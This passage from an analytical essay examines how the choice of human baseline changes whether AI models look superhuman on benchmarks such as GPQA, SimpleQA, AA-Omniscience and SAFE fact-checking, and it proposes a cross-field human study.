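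But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded (41%), compared with 12 of all 56 (21%). If the 31 others had also had workable plans and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes. This is probably too optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

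After the reanalysis, a lack of hands-on skill is a less convincing explanation on its own, but the reanalysis doesn't show how much better than the internet group people would have done with correct advice. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but they used the same generous way of counting. It is also hard to tell how much of the models' bad advice was due to the novices' poor questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit.

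Such trials are slow to organise. This one took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The written tests can be repeated within days of a model's release, so developers will often have to decide on safeguards using new test scores and old laboratory results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a compromise, a written test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built around images selected for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of everyday work. This test could show whether a model can interpret a confusing result, but it would still take a trial with people to show whether a beginner could act on the model's advice.

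## How the choice of baseline changes the verdict on superhuman breadth

The virologists who averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test answered only questions in their own specialties. The models that outscored them can also answer questions about contract law, pop music and the towns of Colombia. People who say a model knows more than anyone alive usually mean this range. A model's breadth is the number of fields in which it meets some standard, such as a specialist's score.

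Most published scores are averages, and an average over many fields can hide how broad a model is. Suppose specialists score 65% in each of ten fields. A model that scores 60% in every field doesn't beat the specialists in any of them. Another model that scores 90% in six fields and 15% in the other four also averages 60%, but it beats the specialists in six fields.

### One person or a team of specialists

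A model on a broad test can face three human opponents: one person who answers everything from memory, the same person with a search engine, or a team in which each question goes to someone trained in its field. Let e be the score of a specialist in her own field and s her score in other people's fields when she can search. If a test has n equally weighted fields,

one searching person's score = s + (e − s) / n

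team of specialists' score = e

GPQA provides real values for both letters. Experts scored 65% in their own fields, and skilled non-experts with the web scored 34%. The test covers biology, physics and chemistry, so one scientist with web access would average about 44% if the fields counted equally:

34 + (65 − 34) / 3 ≈ 44%

A biologist, a physicist and a chemist who each answered the questions in their own field would score 65% as a team. After correcting for guessing, the team's score is 53%, and that of one scientist answering all the questions is 26%. Nobody measured how a lone scientist would score without web access. If she still scored 65% in her own field and guessed on everything else, she would get about 38% before the correction for guessing.

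A model that scored 50% in all three fields would therefore beat the lone scientist and lose to the team.

The lone scientist's score also falls as the test gets broader. It would be 37% with ten fields and under 35% with 42, while the team's would stay at 65%. A model that scores 40% in every field would lose to her on a test of up to five fields and beat her on a test of six or more. Adding subjects can therefore make a model look superhuman against one person, even though it knows no more about any of them.

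The team's score depends on how finely the organisers divide the fields. Virology is already a narrow subject, yet single virologists scored far below the latest models, whose 55% to 61% reportedly matches teams of top virologists. A physicist who has to answer all of a test's physics questions is also a generalist, and five physicists from different branches would probably do better.

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA's Diamond subset when Artificial Analysis ran it. OpenAI reported 96.0%, according to the software vendor Vellum. Both scores are far above the human scores of 44% and 65%, but the human scores come from the full set of questions, while Diamond is a selection of questions that experts had mostly answered correctly.

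Astra's lead over a single scientist is too large for this to matter. Even if she answered every Diamond question in her own field correctly, she would need to score about 94% in the other two fields to match Astra, but non-experts with search access scored 34% on the full set.

Astra's lead over the team is harder to work out from GPQA's original trial. At least one of the two experts who tried each Diamond question agreed with its writer. If both agreed on a fraction x of the questions, then

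experts' score on Diamond = (1 + x) / 2

This could be anything from 50% to 100%. To match Astra, both experts would have had to be right on about 93% of the questions. Even the true figure would overstate these experts' accuracy, because their own answers helped decide which questions Diamond includes. OpenAI later avoided this problem by recruiting its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored 69.7%, according to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the o1 model. Astra's 96.3% is about 27 points higher, though a team with a specialist for each branch of the three sciences might do better than OpenAI's experts.

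### Short factual questions

The formula also shows that breadth matters little when a person with a search engine does almost as well outside her field as inside it. In that case, s is close to e, and adding more fields barely lowers her score. This happens with questions she can answer without training once she finds the right page.

SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions are a good example. One asks who received the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award from the IEEE, an engineering society. Another asks which American station first showed a Canadian reality series. Almost anyone can look up the answers, though very few people know them from memory. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions.

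For *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), paid annotators wrote questions, each with a link to a page that supported the answer. A second annotator answered each question independently, and it was kept only if the two answers matched. As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, citing sources, and an automatic grader marked 94.4% of the answers correct.

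The researchers then read the 56 answers the grader had marked wrong. Fifteen were right, which raises the score to 95.9%. Seven were incomplete, such as a year where the question wanted a full date, and six contradicted the page the annotator had cited. The other 28 were answers to faulty questions. For example, one question about the exhibition of John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had two correct answers, because the car was shown in both 2014 and 2015. Without the 28 faulty questions, the annotator was right about 99% of the time.

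The best model in the paper, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 42.7% from memory, and GPT-4o scored 38.2%. So in 2024, a person who could look things up outscored o1-preview by more than 50 points.

The way annotators chose the questions favoured people. Requiring two people to agree removed questions whose answers are hard to find. Annotators also had to drop any draft question that four OpenAI models all answered correctly. This second filter must have lowered the models' scores, but people would probably have scored higher without it too. They got 94.4%, and would presumably have done at least as well on the easy questions that the filter removed. For o1-preview to have matched that score on the unfiltered drafts, annotators would have had to discard about nine in ten as too easy, assuming that it would have answered all of those correctly. Claude models, which weren't used in the filtering,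 didn't do better than OpenAI's. The best of them got 28.9%, though it declined to answer more than a third of the questions.

No human took SimpleQA from memory. An unaided person would probably score close to zero, so o1-preview would have looked vastly superhuman by comparison. If that person's score were zero, the formula from the beginning implies that search would raise it by about 2.2 times the gap between the person and the model.

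Models have since narrowed the gap. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the test to 1,000 questions for *SimpleQA Verified*, correcting wrong answers and removing near-duplicates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score from memory, at 55.3%. Google DeepMind (2025) later reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody has checked how people do on the shorter test, but if they would still score about 95%, their lead had fallen to about 23 points by December 2025.

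The gap disappears when the model can search too. DeepSeek reports 97.1% on the original SimpleQA for its V3.2-Exp model with tools, and Haas and colleagues found that models with tools scored nearly perfectly on their version. Since about 3% of the original questions are faulty, both the model and the person have reached roughly the highest score possible. Models can therefore appear far above people, far below them or about equal on the same questions, depending on who is allowed to search.

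This is probably true of other benchmarks besides SimpleQA. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test based on what many users ask about, and its developers required every answer to be in Wikipedia so that models would probably have seen it in training. People can look up those answers too, so a model with a high score would show impressive recall but have little advantage over a person with a browser.

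### Wrong answers given with confidence

A person who has looked something up can usually tell whether she found it, but models answering from memory are much worse at telling what they know. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and answered almost 44% of the full set incorrectly. Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third, answering 19.2% of the full set correctly and 16% incorrectly. The two models were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted, at 55.9% and 54.1%. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, the models consistently overstated it.

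Part of Gemini's lead over Claude came from guessing more often, so it is hard to tell how much came from greater knowledge. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that, in the organisation's own runs of the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% when given the questions alone. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that this was "a guessing game, not a test", with no penalty for mistakes. The average share of questions declined then fell from 15% to less than 1%.

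The new instruction makes models easier to compare with each other, but it measures everything a model can come up with, including answers it doesn't reliably know. A fair comparison would give people the same instruction, because someone who half remembers a date might leave the question blank when that is allowed but get it right when asked to guess.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, took the opposite approach. They told models to answer only when confident and deducted a point for each mistake. Their test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative publications and aimed for facts that only an expert would know, such as which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. The main result is a net score:

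net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right, which tied for the highest accuracy, but it answered 81% of the rest wrongly, or about 49% of all the questions. Jackson and colleagues call that 81% the hallucination rate. People easily misread it, as the blogger karozieminski warns about GPT-5.5's rate of 86%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model didn't get right, so a model that knows a lot can have a high rate and still make few mistakes overall.

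A person who knew nothing about any of the 42 topics, and admitted it every time, would have had a net score of zero and ranked fourth. She would have come last by accuracy, so even the choice of scoring rule can decide whether models are better than someone with no knowledge.

The best models now do much better than that. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%) on a version from October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its net score is 46, so it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly even when told to answer only if confident. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 gives more right answers, but Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Progress since 2025 is greater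 than the scores suggest, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

Jackson and colleagues chose questions that were hard for the models of the time, as HLE did, so the 68% doesn't mean that Fable 5.1 knows 68% of what experts know about these topics.

The AA-Omniscience results include no human score, so the human scores here are invented. A specialist working from memory who scored 80% on her own topic and 0% on the other 41 would average about 2%, more than 60 points below Fable 5.1's 68%. A team with one such specialist for each topic would score 80%, 12 points above the model. Any team that scored above 68% would reverse the verdict.

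The most interesting missing comparison is with a person using a search engine. The answers are short, exact and published. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. In the paper's example of a model declining to answer it, the stated reason is that the model can't be certain without checking a table, which a person with a browser could do. But people searching outside their own field can fail because they don't know its terms. Jackson and colleagues make this point about models, which need to understand a field's acronyms before they can search it efficiently. People's scores could be close to their 94% on SimpleQA or to their 34% on GPQA. Some of the questions are public, so this would be easy to test. Two hundred questions at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours.

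Models make fewer errors when they write long answers. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering three tests, gives rates of 0.7% to 1.0% for the thinking version of GPT-5. The companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, gives rates of roughly 1% to 4%. Search helps here too, but only by a few points, whereas it could add 50 points on SimpleQA. One likely reason is that a model writing at length can leave out facts it doesn't know, while in a quiz someone else chooses the facts. A model can therefore seem very reliable in conversation and still have large gaps in its memory.

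### The "superhuman" fact-checker

Checking a long answer is slow because someone has to verify dozens of separate claims. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers introduced SAFE, a system that does this automatically. It uses a language model to break an answer into individual facts, search Google for each one and decide whether the results support it. VentureBeat reported that the researchers claimed such systems can achieve "superhuman rating performance".

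SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers found that SAFE was right in 76. It was also about 20 times cheaper than the annotators.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticises exaggerated claims, objected that "superhuman" here seemed to mean better than an underpaid online crowd worker. He compared this to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman, when it could beat many casual players but not a master. According to ForkLog, he cautioned that he was going by "a quick read" and couldn't work out much about the human subjects. VentureBeat agreed that the claim would need a comparison with expert fact-checkers, and that readers needed to know the annotators' qualifications, pay and methods.

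The published figures allow a rough estimate of how good the annotators were. Suppose that both sides were right whenever they agreed, and that the annotators were right whenever SAFE lost a disagreement. Then

SAFE's accuracy = 72% + 0.76 × 28% ≈ 93%

annotators' accuracy = 72% + 0.24 × 28% ≈ 79%

Both figures are upper limits, because SAFE and the annotators could have agreed on a mistake. The difference of about 15 points is more reliable, since any mistakes they shared would lower both scores equally. With only 100 disagreements examined, the difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 19 points, so SAFE was clearly more accurate than these annotators.

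But 79% isn't a very demanding standard. If five such annotators rated each fact independently and the majority decided, they would also be right about 93% of the time. Real annotators would do less well, because they tend to get the same confusing claims wrong, and five of them would cost about a hundred times as much as SAFE. Still, the calculation suggests that SAFE's advantage in accuracy was over a single annotator, and that a small group might have matched it.

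Using "superhuman" in the strict sense is also a problem, because settling the 100 disagreements required a more reliable judge than either side. If the judge was a careful person, that person checked the disputed facts better than SAFE did and would have been a much stronger baseline. If the judge was another model, the 76% is only as reliable as that model.

The evidence supports the claim that SAFE outperformed crowd workers at a fraction of the cost. This result is useful to anyone who would otherwise hire crowd workers, including most researchers who need thousands of facts checked. But it is weak evidence of how SAFE would compare with a newspaper's fact-checkers, who can telephone a source or notice that two websites copied the same error.

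### The verdicts side by side

The table lists the main tests covered so far. For studies that tested several models, the table shows the best one or the one the researchers compared most closely with people.

| Test | Human condition | Human score | Model score | Verdict | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | One scientist with the web (calculated) | 44% | GPT-6 Astra, 96.3% on Diamond | Model far ahead | One scientist from memory |
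| GPQA | A specialist for each field | 65%, or 69.7% for OpenAI's experts on Diamond | GPT-6 Astra, 96.3% on Diamond | Model far ahead | A specialist for each branch of a field |
| SimpleQA | Annotator citing sources | 94.4% | o1-preview from memory, 42.7% | Person far ahead | People from memory |
| SimpleQA | Annotator citing sources | 94.4% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with tools, 97.1% | About level | People from memory |
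| AA-Omniscience | None | None | Claude Fable 5.1 from memory, 68% | None possible | Every human condition |
| Rating facts | Crowd workers | At most 79% | SAFE with search, at most 93% | Model ahead | Professional fact-checkers, groups of raters |
| Published hospital cases | Doctors from memory, then with search | 36.1%, then 44.5% | AMIE from memory, 59.1% | Model ahead of both | A specialist for each case |
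| Simulated consultations | Generalist doctors from memory | 19.9% | MAI-DxO without search, 85.5% | Model far ahead | Doctors with search, hospital teams |
| LitQA2 | Biologists with journals, up to a week per quiz | 67.7% | PaperQA2 with search, 66.0% | Level on accuracy, model ahead on precision | Biologists from memory |
| FrontierMath contest | Average team with the internet | 19% | o4-mini, 22% | About level | Teams without the internet |
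| FrontierMath contest | All eight teams combined | 35% | o4-mini, 22% | People ahead | A team with every specialist |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists with the internet | 22.1% | o3, 43.8% | Model ahead | Virologists from memory |
| BrowseComp | People with web search, at least two hours before giving up | 30% | Seed 2.0 with search, 77.3% | Model far ahead | Professional researchers |
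| LiveBrowseComp | People with web search, at least two hours before giving up | 31% | GPT-5.4 with search, 43.2% | Model ahead | Professional researchers |
| K-BrowseComp | Korean speakers with the web, 30 minutes | 15.0% | GPT-5.5 with search, 43.3% | Model ahead | People with more time |
| VeriWeb | People with the web, 12 minutes | 22% | Gemini 2.5 Flash with search, 33% | Model ahead | New people with one to two hours |
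| Invented worlds | People with a supplied search tool | 98% | GPT-5 with the same tool, 65.1% | People ahead | Newer models |

People lead in four rows. Two involve questions that are easy to look up, where the model either had to rely on memory or chose badly between sources. In the third, the combined mathematics teams lead. In the fourth, the biologists lead on LitQA2 if only accuracy is counted, but by too little to be meaningful.

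Many of the models in the table are old, and the rows where people lead or draw are the most likely to be out of date. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI results reported by Vellum. The model would almost certainly win a rerun of Epoch AI's contest. The human scores may have more room to rise than the table suggests, because the low ones mostly come from people who had little time, little reason to try hard or no specialist knowledge of the question.

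None of the tests in the table measured one person across many fields, although that is the comparison people make when they say a model knows more than anyone. The 44% for GPQA was calculated from different people's scores, on the assumption that a physicist searching for chemistry answers does as well as a biologist would and that the three fields are equally hard to search.

Researchers could test this directly by recruiting two specialists from each of ten fields and giving all 20 the same 100 questions, ten from each field. Everyone would answer from memory and then again with a search engine, with up to half an hour per question. Each person's total would show how much one individual can answer across all ten fields, with and without search. The specialists' answers in their own fields would show what a team could do. Those 200 answers would be enough to estimate the team's score to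 within about seven percentage points if the answers were independent.

The study would take at most about 1,000 hours of searching, which would cost $75,000 at $75 an hour. People might cling to their first answers on the second attempt, which is also a weakness of McDuff and colleagues' study of doctors. A separate group that could search from the start would show how much this matters. The researchers would also have to choose the questions before any model had tried them, to avoid HLE's bias against models.
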